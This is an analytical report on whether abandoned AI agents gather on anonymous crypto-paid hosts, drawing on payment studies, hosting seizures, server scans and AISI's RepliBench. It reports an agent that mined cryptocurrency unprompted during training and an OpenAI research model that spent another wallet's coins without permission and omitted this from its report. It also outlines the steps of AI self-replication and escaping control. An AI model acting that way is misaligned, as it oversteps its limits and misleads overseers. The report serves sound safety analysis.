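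The original agent had 13 descendants: two children, called Adam and Eve, then six agents in the next generation, four in the one after and one in the last. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. That would rent a graphics chip at $48 a day for about six and a half years, if the wallet's coins kept their value.

One survivor in 14 is a poor guide to how long an ordinary abandoned agent would last. The experiment's rules required unsuccessful agents to stop, so an agent could disappear with money left. But the developers also stepped in when things went badly, which could have kept agents running longer. Traders with automated tools bought up each new agent's token as soon as it appeared, leaving little for anyone else, and the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to get around them. The developers also had a kill switch. Hu and Rong argue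 that this kind of help made the experiment less wild than its designers had intended. An abandoned agent in the same market would have had to deal with the traders without help.

The income also depended on speculative demand. One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that money poured into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed. Speculators bought the tokens hoping to sell them to other speculators, and that market cooled later in the experiment. Truth Terminal's tokens and its $50,000 gift came from much the same period and crowd. X could also cut the agents off. It limits how often an account can post and requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools.

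These cases involve a handful of agents, but *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a whole market, x402 payments in USDC on Base, a blockchain associated with Coinbase. The study decoded payments submitted from the addresses of 21 known facilitators and kept only those that matched an actual transfer of the same amount between the same parties. In 30 days, it found 11.64 million payments from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, worth only $639,049 in total.

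The average payment was therefore about five cents. That is too small for a bank card, since processors commonly charge about 30 cents per payment plus a percentage. This supports the claim that agents need a different way to pay. But the average seller took in only $7.58 over the 30 days, or 25 cents a day. The cheap agent in the table needs 89 cents a day, so even if every seller were an agent, the average one would have covered less than a third of its costs.

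The same total gives a rough upper limit on the number of agents the whole market could support. If all $639,049 had gone to agents in exactly the amounts they needed, it would have kept about 24,000 cheap agents running, or 2,900 with the leading model, or 440 on rented chips. The true number must be far lower, because many sellers are ordinary companies that charge for data, and income never matches each agent's needs so exactly. The limit covers only this market, and agents can also earn on other blockchains, in other coins or from customers who pay in some other way.

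Some of the payments may not be real trade either. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), another study of x402 on Base, concludes that the number of payments can't be read as adoption. The facilitator covers the transaction fee and the blockchain doesn't show who controls each address, so somebody can pay their own wallets repeatedly to look busy, at almost no cost. The study found networks of payments centred on one address, with machine-like timing. Jin and colleagues' market has five sellers for every buyer, which would be odd for ordinary shops. One operator paying many of its own addresses could produce that ratio, but so could a few customers trying many small services.

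Counts of registered agents are even less useful. Agents can register an identity on a public blockchain under the ERC-8004 standard, and Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 of these identities across 26 networks in August 2026. The BNB Smart Chain network had 62 per cent of the identities but only 2 per cent of the user feedback on agents, so many of its registrations may never have had a customer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied the same registry when it had about 170,000 entries, because nobody knew whether those entries corresponded to working agents.

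Most agent failures go unreported. Someone who switches off an agent after losing $40 in two weeks rarely writes about it, and companies prefer to publish demonstrations that went smoothly. This survivorship bias makes agents look better at earning than they are. Wen pointed out that an agent or owner with a profitable strategy has good reason to keep it secret, which creates a bias in the other direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

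People were involved with every agent in these accounts while it was earning money. samiopenlife had a daily budget, Circle's agents had spending limits set by their builders, and Spore.fun had developers who repaired it. None of the evidence shows an agent covering its own costs after its operator left.

### Money taken without permission

An agent could also keep running longer by using money or computing power it has no right to use. In two cases from AI developers, models took resources without being told to, though in neither case is the money known to have paid for hosting.

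ROME is a model for carrying out long tasks with software tools, built by researchers associated with the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' report, they were first alerted when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers on which they were training the model. They suspected a configuration mistake or a break-in, but when they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the agent had caused the traffic. It had used some of the graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. No one had instructed it to do this, and none of its tasks required it.

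Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that the developers then tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training. It is unclear why the model started mining. Live Science suggests that its training data may have included examples of mining. If so, the behaviour would be closer to imitation than to a plan for raising funds.

Mining would do little for an agent that pays its own rent, because a chip's owner would probably mine with it if that earned more than renting it out. Mining is profitable for the agent only when somebody else covers the bill, as Alibaba's researchers did for ROME and as an absent operator's bank card would. The larger bill might reveal the agent, as the DN42 agent's bill did. The cloud company's security system raised the alarm about ROME, but a small host may have nothing comparable.

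OpenAI disclosed the other case in October 2026. On 26 June, an internal research model had been asked to update a crypto trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network whose coins have little real value. The task came with no funded wallet and no permission to spend coins. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how the model tried and failed to get free practice coins, then checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough coins and used them. In its reasoning log, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the coins were worth nothing.

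The model left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, three months after it happened, in an audit of earlier runs. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the company has since added safeguards against live internet access in similar cases.

The case is limited evidence because the model took practice coins, gave their worthlessness as a reason, and might have left real money alone. It also took the coins to finish a task. The case does support one point made by Marino and Juels, that an agent may look for money without being told to when a job requires some. It also shows that a company with full records of its own model can take months to notice a small unauthorised payment.

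### What stops an agent that still has money

An agent can stop with years of credit left, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the kind of host. Without maintenance, a disk can fill up with old records, a website that the agent reads can change its layout, or a credential can expire, as the DN42 agent's key was due to do within a week. Capable agents can repair some of these problems themselves. Wen's automatons edit their own code and decide whether to install new versions, which may help them keep up with such changes but also lets them break themselves.

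An agent may also stop working because its model is withdrawn. Companies that sell inference withdraw old models from time to time, and requests for a withdrawn model fail unless the seller redirects them to a newer one. Sellers normally warn customers in advance, but nobody reads the warnings sent to an abandoned agent's mailbox. If a model were available for two years, for example, an agent with ten years of credit would run for at most two, unless the seller redirected its requests or the agent could change models by itself. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own rented chip avoids this problem, because nobody can withdraw the copy on its disk, but it has the shortest runway in the table.

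These causes affect anonymous and ordinary hosting about equally. Hosts themselves probably fail more often in the anonymous segment, where many companies are small, some are resellers that depend on another company's continued tolerance, and a few are criminal. No published closure rate for such hosts has turned up, so the rates used here are assumptions. Suppose that a small crypto-paid host has a 20 per cent chance of closing in any year and a large, established one has a 5 per cent chance. If $500 pays for 100 months on a $5-a-month server, the hosting would last 3.8 years on average at the small host and 6.8 years at the large one. The chance of it lasting the full 100 months would be 16 per cent at the small host and 65 per cent at the large one.

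Host closures hardly affect an agent with a few weeks of credit. An agent with 45 days of credit left at the small host has a 97 per cent chance of using it all. Closures matter for the rare agents with enough credit to run for a long time, which could come to make up a large share of the agents running on any given day.

Seizures and complaints also affect some of these hosts more than others. Police and sanctions bodies go after bulletproof hosts, and when they succeed, prepaid credit there becomes worthless. An abandoned agent at a reseller like MaxiDed could also lose its machine if the upstream company closed the reseller's whole account over other customers' activity. Money is safer on a decentralized market because unspent escrow is returned, but the agent can use it only if it holds the keys and is still running somewhere.

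Even an agent that earned enough to cover its costs would face these risks. On a single small host with the assumed 20 per cent closure rate, it would last about four and a half years on average. To last longer, it would have to notice that the host was closing and move before the server shut down.

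## Whether abandoned agents are over-represented there

Most prepaid agents would stop within weeks or months of losing their operators, while a rare self-funding one could run for years. Whether abandoned agents are over-represented in the anonymous segment depends on how many of each kind it gets and on how long abandoned agents last on ordinary hosting, where far more agents start.

### Inflow and the number running

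Abandoned agents are over-represented in the anonymous segment if it has a larger share of them than of all agents. This can be true of the agents abandoned each month but false of the abandoned agents running at any moment, or the reverse. For each kind of hosting, the number running is the number abandoned per month times the average number of months until they stop.

Suppose that operators abandon 1,000 agents a month, 950 on ordinary hosting and 50 in the anonymous segment, and that the segment has 5 per cent of all agents, so its operators abandon theirs at the same rate as everyone else. Abandoned agents on ordinary hosting run for another 9 months on average. Those in the anonymous segment run for 1.5 months, the average credit left when an operator who buys 90 days at a time disappears. Once the totals are stable, 950 × 9 = 8,550 abandoned agents are running on ordinary hosting and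 50 × 1.5 = 75 in the segment. The segment therefore has 5 per cent of newly abandoned agents but only 0.9 per cent of the abandoned agents still running.

If one of the 50 agents each month, or 2 per cent, funded itself and lasted 60 months, the segment would hold about 134 running agents, or 1.5 per cent of the total. About 74 of these would come from the other 49 agents a month, and 60 would be self-funding. If half of the 50 funded themselves, the segment would hold about 1,538, or 15 per cent.

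In the first case, ordinary hosting receives 19 times as many abandoned agents as anonymous and crypto-paid hosting, and each lasts six times as long, so 114 times as many are running on ordinary hosting. Self-funding agents change the result because one agent that lasts 60 months adds as much to the average number running as 40 agents that last 1.5 months each.

These figures are all assumptions. The 9-month figure is especially doubtful, because it averages cards that a bank cancels within weeks with cards that keep paying for years. The table shows how the segment's share changes with that figure and with the proportion of its abandoned agents that fund themselves.

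| Segment's abandoned agents that fund themselves | Running in the segment | Segment's share if ordinary ones last 3 months | If they last 9 months | If they last 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 134 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 13% | 455 | 14% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1,538 | 35% | 15% | 6.3% |

In the 9-month column, about 13 per cent of the segment's abandoned agents would have to fund themselves for its share of abandoned agents still running to match its 5 per cent share of all agents. If all of them did, its share would still be only 26 per cent. No agent is known to have covered its own costs after its operator left, so 13 per cent is a demanding requirement for the view that abandoned agents gather in this segment.

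The table gives long-run figures, and if agents last 60 months, their numbers take 60 months to build up fully. One year after operators began abandoning self-funding agents, the segment's figure in the 50 per cent case would be 3.8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the long run. Wen released the automaton only in February 2026, so a survey done this early would find few such agents even if the gathering view were right.

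### Where agents run

Scans of the internet give some idea of how agents divide between the two kinds of hosting. The best evidence concerns OpenClaw, because its control panel is a web page that many people have left open to the internet. Scanning companies send requests to huge numbers of addresses and recognise the panel by its title or other details of the reply. The address shows whose network the machine is on.

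*OpenClaw in the Wild*, a post by the scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 exposed panels on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. At least 30 per cent seemed to be on Alibaba Cloud. Three days later, the security company Hunt.io published a scan in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). It found over 17,500 panels and looked up the networks of 2,500 addresses, of which 98.6 per cent belonged to cloud or hosting companies. DigitalOcean had 35.2 per cent, Alibaba 26.4 per cent and Tencent 12.3 per cent. A larger scan by SecurityScorecard, reported by Techzine, found 40,214 installations, 45 per cent of them on Alibaba.

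At the end of March, the security blogger CyberDesserts queried Censys's data and reported 63,070 live OpenClaw installations, about half of them at Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026).

Alibaba's share varies from about 19 to 45 per cent across these four counts, probably partly because their methods of recognising the software differed. In all four, a few big cloud companies host a large part of the installations. Those companies bill an account holder, and the Chinese ones normally verify customers' real names for servers in mainland China. This supports the stay-put view, at least for where agents start.

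None of the scans separates anonymous hosts from the rest. About a quarter of Hunt.io's sample was outside the three largest companies, and some of those addresses could belong to small hosts that take cryptocurrency without asking for a name. Servers resold by anonymous hosts would be hidden among the big companies' addresses, as MaxiDed's were.

The scans also miss people who hide their panels, and they are probably the people most likely to rent anonymously. Censys warns that its Alibaba figure may reflect what it can see, because many operators reportedly reach their agents through Cloudflare tunnels, which leave no panel exposed. If 1 per cent of exposed panels were in the anonymous segment, and operators there were a fifth as likely as others to leave theirs exposed, the segment's true share of installations would be about 5 per cent.

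Scanners also miss most agents on laptops. Hunt.io concludes from its 98.6 per cent figure that most OpenClaw installations are deliberate ones on servers, but its scan can't show this, because a home router would usually hide a laptop's panel. This is true whatever OpenClaw's default setting is. Censys says that it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, while SecurityScorecard, according to Techzine, says that it accepts them from anywhere. Agents on laptops don't weaken the stay-put view, since they are also outside the anonymous segment.

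It is hard to tell from the later counts how many operators gave up. CyberDesserts compares its count of 63,070 panels with a February peak of 135,000 reported by SecurityScorecard, and infers a fall of roughly 53 per cent in six weeks. But a week later, on 7 April, Censys itself counted 85,478, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). Some of the apparent fall probably comes from CyberDesserts's query, which covered only four network ports, the numbered channels on which a program listens. Hunt.io had found more than half of the panels on ports other than OpenClaw's usual one. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) gives a later Censys figure of more than 54,000, apparently from July.

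As CyberDesserts points out, an operator can close the port and leave OpenClaw running, so an agent may still be running after its panel disappears from a scan. Somebody normally has to act to close the port, and an absent operator won't. The panels still open after months of security warnings should therefore include a higher proportion of abandoned agents than the ones that disappeared. Nobody has published a check of which panels belong to abandoned agents. If one in ten of the 54,000 had lost its operator, that would be 5,400 agents, 18 times as many as the 300 or so that Akash might be hosting in total.

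Interest in OpenClaw seems to have peaked. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the public registry of OpenClaw "skills", written instructions that tell an agent how to do something. The number of skills nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of 2026, and then monthly additions and work on the main program both fell from their spring peaks. These figures describe developers, and an operator may keep using an agent without publishing a skill. Still, some people presumably stop checking what they installed when interest fades.

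A burst of abandonment gives a different result from the steady flow in the example. Suppose that operators abandon 10,000 agents in one month, 500 of them in the anonymous segment, and that ten of those 500 fund themselves. If all the others run for the average times above, 490 of the anonymous agents have stopped after two months, while all 9,500 ordinary ones are still running. The segment then holds 0.1 per cent of the surviving agents. After nine months the ordinary agents have stopped too, and only the ten self-funding ones remain. Real running times vary, so the change would be more gradual, but the stay-put view could describe the first year after a boom and the gathering view the years after that.

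### Registered agents without customers

Anonymous operators might abandon their agents more often than other operators do. No published study compares the two groups. The closest evidence comes from the ERC-8004 registries, where each agent's entry belongs to a blockchain wallet whose owner need not give a name.

An entry is supposed to point to a file that describes the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* followed 173,473 entries on three blockchains until 13 May 2026 and found that 53 per cent of those on Ethereum, 37 per cent on Base and 9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain had never pointed to anything. The great majority of owners who added the pointer after registering did so within a day, so an entry still empty after that will probably stay empty. Only 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file that listed at least one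 service. The abstract calls these services "live", but the study's classification requires only that the file lists one.

Many of the entries never had a working agent behind them, so these figures are not an abandonment rate of 85 per cent or more. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 48 per cent of the entries, and the top 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of them. An agent must have run before it can be abandoned, so empty entries add nothing to the monthly inflow.

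In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, OB-David classifies about 95 per cent of Ethereum's registered agents as "zombies". The term seems to mean agents with no recorded customers, since 95.19 per cent had none by 9 June. The other study's data show the same proportion a month earlier, when only 1,559 of 32,343 agents had received any feedback.

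That is good evidence that few registered agents have customers who leave reviews on the blockchain, but an agent can be active without such customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 91 per cent of the agents with a usable description advertise trading, and a program that trades for its owner may never have a customer. Commenters on OB-David's post also pointed out that agents may do most of their work off the blockchain.

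The amount of feedback also varies by blockchain. Jin and colleagues found 10.32 feedback records per agent on Base and 0.11 on Ethereum, where OB-David thinks transaction fees discourage feedback. On Base, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found signs that 90.6 per cent of the reviewers were coordinated fakes. By May, 28,592 of the 50,985 agents on Base had feedback, but without those reviewers the number falls to about 3,800, or 7 per cent of all agents on Base. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, likewise found that most evidence of agents operating came from a small subset.

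The registries don't record where an agent runs either. An agent with a blockchain identity can run on an AWS server that its owner pays for by card, and one of the platforms in the May study registers identities for cloud servers in bulk. Even a perfect measure of abandonment among registered agents would therefore combine agents on ordinary hosting with agents on anonymous hosting.

Even if anonymous operators abandoned agents much more often than others, the effect on the number running would be limited. In the example, ordinary agents last six times as long, so anonymous operators would have to abandon theirs six times as often for the segment to reach even 5 per cent of abandoned agents still running. At three times the rate, the segment would receive 150 a month and have 225 running, or 2.6 per cent.

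A customer who loses interest in a prepaid server can let it lapse, as may have happened with many of the 45 per cent of MaxiDed's servers that stopped when their first term ended. A customer who pays by card has to cancel, and if they forget, the abandoned agent can keep running for as long as the card works. The segment could therefore have a higher abandonment rate without contradicting the self-clearing view.

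### Forgotten machines on ordinary hosting

The stay-put view is stronger if ordinary servers keep running for years after people forget them. Censys measured something similar for four business programs, including Jenkins, which automates software builds, and Microsoft's SharePoint Server. From January 2024 to May 2026, the oldest versions' share of each program's installations changed by about one percentage point or less. Help Net Security describes these old installations as probably abandoned.

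Few people would install a years-old version today, so if the oldest group kept its share for 28 months, its machines were not disappearing much faster than the rest. Many forgotten servers would then last well over 9 months, and the 24-month column of the table would be more accurate. In that column, the anonymous segment has 0.3 per cent of the running abandoned agents if none of its agents fund themselves, and 6.3 per cent if half do.

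The evidence is weaker than it first looks. The news report gives the change in each group's share but not the share itself, and a fall of one percentage point would be small for a group with 30 per cent of installations and very large for one with 2 per cent. Companies often run such programs on their own machines or through a company account, so there may be no personal card that could be declined. Unlike a forgotten Jenkins server, an agent also needs a working model account.

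An old software version is also poor evidence that the owner has gone. n8n, a program used to connect AI agents to other services, had 113,926 exposed servers in July 2026. Of those that reported a version, 76.1 per cent were running one with at least one critical flaw. It is much more likely that most of these servers' owners were slow to update than that they had all disappeared.

Cleo's file-transfer software provides a better test, because its owners had an urgent reason to respond. Exposed Cleo servers had been upgrading at a median rate of 1.9 per cent a month until the American government listed two critical flaws as under active attack and a ransomware gang claimed to have used them. By January 2025, 63 per cent of the servers that Censys saw again had moved to a newer version. The other 37 per cent would include any abandoned servers that had not updated automatically, but also servers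 whose owners were slow to act. Servers that owners took offline are not counted. So up to about a third of the Cleo servers still online might have been abandoned. Nobody has run the same test on servers rented for agents.

### Whether an abandoned agent could move

The example so far assumes that every abandoned agent stays where it is. But 19 times as many start on ordinary hosting as on anonymous hosting, so if even a small share of them moved to anonymous hosting, they could outnumber the agents that started there.

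AISI's *RepliBench* tested the skills that moving would require. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and it published the benchmark in April 2025. It was studying agents that copy themselves across the internet without permission, and it divided that ability into four parts:

- obtaining the model's weights, the files that make up a trained model
- obtaining money or computing power
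- installing a copy on new machines
- keeping the copy running and out of human control for a long time

The benchmark has 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in total according to the abstract of the full paper, *RepliBench*. In one family, the model had to sign up for an AWS account, including simulated e-mail and text-message checks. In another, it had to install a working copy of itself on another machine and see whether that copy could do the same. AISI ran the tests in closed environments and simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible.

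In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that was true in nine families. The measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts would pass.

Models were good at navigating computing providers' websites, choosing servers of a suitable size and making cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching fake identity card that would fool a simple checking system. Some tried to draw the card from scratch with graphics code. The models also struggled to set up copies of an agent that would keep running reliably.

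The models' failure to pass identity checks supports the view that abandoned agents gather on anonymous hosts. The models could already rent a server and pay in cryptocurrency, and these hosts don't ask for identification. An abandoned agent that calls a vendor's model also wouldn't need to obtain weights, which was one of the harder parts of the benchmark when security was realistic. It would only have to copy its program, memory and keys, provided that its model account kept working. The weak results on reliable deployment are evidence against the view, because an agent that moves and then crashes within a week adds almost nothing to the number running.

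However, these results are old, so the failures of 2025 can't be taken as the limits of current models. AISI found a clear upward trend and expected models to do much better on identity checks as image generation improved. Its December 2025 trends report included later results, but only up to the third quarter of that year and for models it did not name. By June 2026, OpenAI's research model could find and spend somebody else's practice coins when a task needed them, without being told how.

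AISI argues that a model that can't do every component task in the benchmark probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Real systems are also more complicated than simulated ones, and AISI says that tests of the whole sequence in realistic conditions still have to be developed. Some failures may not show inability, because models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. The results would be the same for an agent that can't move and one that can but chooses not to.

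A small amount of movement to anonymous hosting could change whether abandoned agents are over-represented there, but only if the agents that moved could also pay. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 950 agents abandoned each month on ordinary hosting moved to the anonymous segment soon afterwards and then funded themselves for 60 months. They would add 570 to the number running there and raise the segment's share from 0.9 to about 7 per cent. If they earned nothing and each lasted 1.5 months, they would add about 14, and the share would be 1 per cent.

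Most agents on card-paid servers would struggle to move to crypto-paid hosting. The host charges the operator's card automatically, so the agent may have no wallet, and it would have to earn or take its first payment before it could rent a server. It would also need to know that its current server was going to be shut off. The host sends warnings to the billing email address, and an agent that can't read that mailbox will keep working normally until the shutdown.

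## What can still be seen when the payer is unknown

Every figure so far for abandoned agents on anonymous hosting is based on assumptions, because a host that doesn't know its customers can't check which of them are still there. Anonymous payment rarely removes all payment-based evidence of who owns an agent, though. A public ledger, the host's own files or the bill for the agent's model can still lead to a person, but they are much better at showing who once paid than whether that person is still around.

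### Following a payment on a public ledger

Suppose an operator buys $500 of a stablecoin at an exchange, moves it to a wallet and pays a host $5 a month from there. Anyone who knows the host's address can see that the payments come from the wallet, and that the wallet's money came from an address belonging to the exchange. The public ledger doesn't name the exchange's customer, but the exchange has usually verified the customer's identity, so an investigator with a court order can get a name from the exchange that the host never had.

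Most trails are longer, and analysts shorten them by working out which addresses belong to the same person. A Bitcoin wallet usually holds its coins as separate sums at separate addresses, and a large payment has to combine several of them. Each sum needs a signature from its own key, so analysts infer that one holder controls every address that contributed. If addresses A and B together pay a host, and B and C later pay for something else, all three probably belong to one person. If C once received coins from an exchange, analysts can link the hosting payment to that exchange, even though A had no transactions with it.

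The inference fails when a service combines many people's coins in one transaction. It also doesn't work on ledgers such as Ethereum's, where an ordinary payment comes from a single address. Analysts there link addresses in other ways, for example when two addresses both pay into the deposit address an exchange has given to one customer. Each link is only probable, so a long chain of them can lead to the wrong person.

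*International Operation Dismantles EUR 336 Million Ransomware Laundering Pipeline AudiA6*, by the tracing company TRM Labs, reports that 600 to 760 services receive ransomware money in a given year, but that the top five take 42 to 57 per cent of it. Investigators can therefore follow up much of the money by questioning five companies. However, TRM says criminals choose such services partly because the services tolerate crime, so their customer records may be poor. The figures also describe criminals cashing out, whereas anyone looking for an agent's operator has to trace payments back to where the operator bought the coins.

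Tracing largely stops when a payer uses a coin that hides payments, such as Monero. According to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Flows to Human Trafficking Services Jump 85% to Hundreds of Millions*, Chainalysis saw growing use of Monero to launder income from sales of child abuse material in 2025.

### What a pattern of top-ups can show

A host paid from a public wallet can see how much money is left in it, which a card payment never reveals. A wallet with $300 in it can pay for a $5-a-month server for another five years if it has no other expenses. The host may also see the wallet earning money, or buying inference a few cents at a time, which suggests that a program holds the keys. The host sees none of this if the customer pays through a processor or straight from an exchange.

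Payment timing is harder to interpret. Someone who tops up by hand tends to leave an uneven record, with round sums, payments during waking hours, a gap over a holiday and a late payment after a warning. A program usually pays the same amount on the same day, or whenever the balance falls to a set level. But a living customer can also automate payments, and most people who want a server to stay online have good reason to.

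The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose that a host thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a customer has gone. The customer's wallet pays automatically, and in any month the payment goes through 99 per cent of the time if the customer is there to fix problems and 98 per cent of the time if not. After 12 payments in a row, the odds that the customer has gone change by a factor of

(0.98 ÷ 0.99)¹² ≈ 0.89

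and the chance falls from 10 per cent to 9. A year of perfect payments has told the host almost nothing. If the host knew that the customer paid by hand and missed only one payment in 20, a single missed payment would raise the chance from 10 to 69 per cent. The host rarely knows this, though, and by then the balance may be nearly gone.

Events that call for a decision are especially useful. If a host raises its price from $5 to $6 and a wallet keeps sending $5 until the server stops, probably nobody was reading the notices. If the payment changes to $6, either a person or a capable agent has read them. The wallet's other activity can also help. If a wallet used to make 20 varied payments a month and now makes only the hosting payment, its owner may be gone, but may equally have moved to a new wallet and kept this one for hosting.

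### The Virtualine seizure

Police can learn more than outsiders if they obtain the host's own files. The most recent large example is Virtualine, a Russian-speaking bulletproof host. On 27 October 2026, American prosecutors announced that they had seized its main website under a court order. According to the US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine also traded as Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech, and told users of a criminal forum that they could use the host for anything illegal except "child contents and terrorism activities".

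Prosecutors say Virtualine broke that rule itself. In January 2026, about a month after it gave an internet address to a forum that sold sexual images of minors and adults, it began to receive notices about the images from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, an American child protection centre and a victim's lawyer. Virtualine kept the forum online and helped it build a new site. From March it also sold an "additional protection plan" that let customers who had attracted an official request move to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine". These allegations come from court records and have not been tested at trial. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) reports that Virtualine disputed them within hours, in an open letter on a second website.

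The FBI worked with Britain's National Crime Agency and police from the German state of Hesse and the central Netherlands. Dutch police said in a statement that officers seized dozens of servers while the FBI and German police acted against suspects, cryptocurrency and infrastructure. Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster* carries the statement without naming the host. The servers were in a data centre in the province of Limburg, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*, and seizing them took hundreds of virtual servers offline.

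The Dutch police also obtained data on more than 3,000 customers and said they were taking further action against them. There were several times more customers than virtual servers that went offline, so many of the customers probably rented elsewhere or had already left. MaxiDed's records listed more than twice as many buyers, but over a longer period. Virtualine was far from the largest of the dozens of such hosts that TRM tracks, at least by total receipts. This is consistent with the assumption that bulletproof hosts together are at least ten times MaxiDed's size.

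Nobody has said how many of the 3,000 records contain a real name. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* casts doubt on how useful the data will be, since hosts of this kind seldom ask for personal details and criminals are good at hiding them. It also reports that the authorities had announced no arrests. Dutch police seized about 250 servers from another bulletproof host in November 2025. According to TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting*, that host reportedly kept no logs and asked customers only for a username and password, so its customer list would contain usernames rather than real names.

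Seized disks can be more informative than the list. A disk from a server that ran an agent would normally hold the operator's instructions, a log of what the agent did and the key to its model account, all readable unless the operator had encrypted them. The authorities have not said whether any of Virtualine's customers ran AI agents.

Virtualine advertised a payment option called "BTC [NO-AML]", short for Bitcoin without anti-money-laundering checks. Customers paid into "unhosted" addresses, whose keys Virtualine held itself, so no exchange screened the incoming money. But Bitcoin's public ledger still recorded the payments, and the FBI says it could trace some of them directly to criminal groups.

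TRM published a breakdown, which Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, summarises. It covers direct payments in 2026 from "customers and attributed counterparties":

| Source of payment | Share of direct payments |
|---|---|
| A Russian drug marketplace | nearly 44% |
| A sextortion scheme | nearly 17% |
| A cryptocurrency mixer | almost 13% |
| Ransomware groups | nearly 5% |
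| Other cybercrime services | 3% |
| Malware | 2% |

About a sixth of the money is missing from this list. TRM also says that Virtualine received almost a fifth of the illicit money sent to the bulletproof hosts it tracks, more than any other.

The breakdown lists kinds of payer, and only some of its rows would help anyone find a person. A mixer pools many people's coins so that outsiders can't tell whose are whose, so TRM could identify the service that sent an eighth of the money but probably not the customer. The marketplace's 44 per cent might have come from the marketplace paying for its own servers, or from many dealers paying from balances they held there. TRM can label these sources because they are large and notorious. Someone renting a small server for a harmless agent would probably not appear in the breakdown.

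The Russian news site CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) reports that in 2026 the operators of StealC, a program that steals passwords, paid the host often enough to suggest to TRM that they had a standing arrangement. This is good evidence that they were customers, but the payments could have looked the same if the operators had disappeared and left a script to pay the host.

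TRM gave a similar warning about the host itself, writing that seizing a domain "does not, by itself, establish that the operator has stopped working" and that customers may still be able to reach their servers. An agent on a Virtualine machine outside Limburg might have kept running without interruption. If the agent's operator had gone, the police's follow-up messages would get no answer, but police should expect the same silence from an active ransomware gang.

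### The account that pays for the model

Most agents have an inference bill as well as a hosting bill. An operator can rent a server without giving a name and still buy inference with a bank card, perhaps because the best models are hard to get any other way. In that case, there is a record of who pays for the inference.

To connect the server to a model account, an investigator starts from the server's internet address. The host, or the network above it, can see that the server contacts a model company every hour, although it can't read the encrypted messages. The model company can look up which account sent requests from that address at those times, and its billing records may lead to a cardholder. This requires the cooperation of several companies and usually a court order, so it is realistic if the agent commits fraud but unlikely if the agent just keeps running.

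The name on the model account may still be wrong. If a thief runs an agent on a stolen key, the account is in the victim's name, as it was when thieves spent METR's credits. If the operator bought access through a company that resells several vendors' models, the model company sees only the reseller, just as a hosting company does when its servers are resold.

If an agent in the anonymous segment uses a model account paid for by bank card, that account also limits how long the agent can run, however much credit is left on the server.

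The model company can also notice that an operator has gone more easily than the host can. If it keeps the text of requests, it may see that a timer started every one for the past six months and that no person wrote to the agent in that time. Once the card fails, it may see the program still sending hourly requests to a closed account, which a person who cared about the agent would probably have fixed within days. Neither sign is conclusive, since many living operators leave a working agent alone or forget to switch off a broken one. Companies also differ in how much text they keep, and some promise business customers to keep none.

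This signal disappears when the agent pays for its model from its own wallet, because the seller may then hold only a wallet address. Conway Cloud sells inference this way, and x402 lets any seller do the same. The ledger may still lead to an exchange where somebody bought the first coins, but if the agent has since covered its costs from its earnings, that purchase doesn't show who controls it today.

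An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own rented machine leaves no account with a model company to trace. Renting a graphics chip to run the model would use up the operator's money much sooner, but a small enough model can run on the processor of a cheap server. Such an agent could last for years on a prepaid balance, although it would be less capable than one that called a commercial model. This setup will become more practical as small models improve.

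### Past payers and absent operators

The traces differ in who holds them and in what they can establish.

| Trace | Who can see it | Who paid | Whether the operator is there now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments on a public ledger | Anyone | An exchange's customer, if the trail reaches one | Little, if payments are automatic |
| Host's signup records | The host, or police after a seizure | Sometimes an e-mail address or a nickname | Nothing after the day of signup |
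| Logins to the server | The host, if it keeps logs | An internet address | A recent login suggests a person; none proves little |
| Model account | The model company | Usually a cardholder | Failed payments, or months without a human message |
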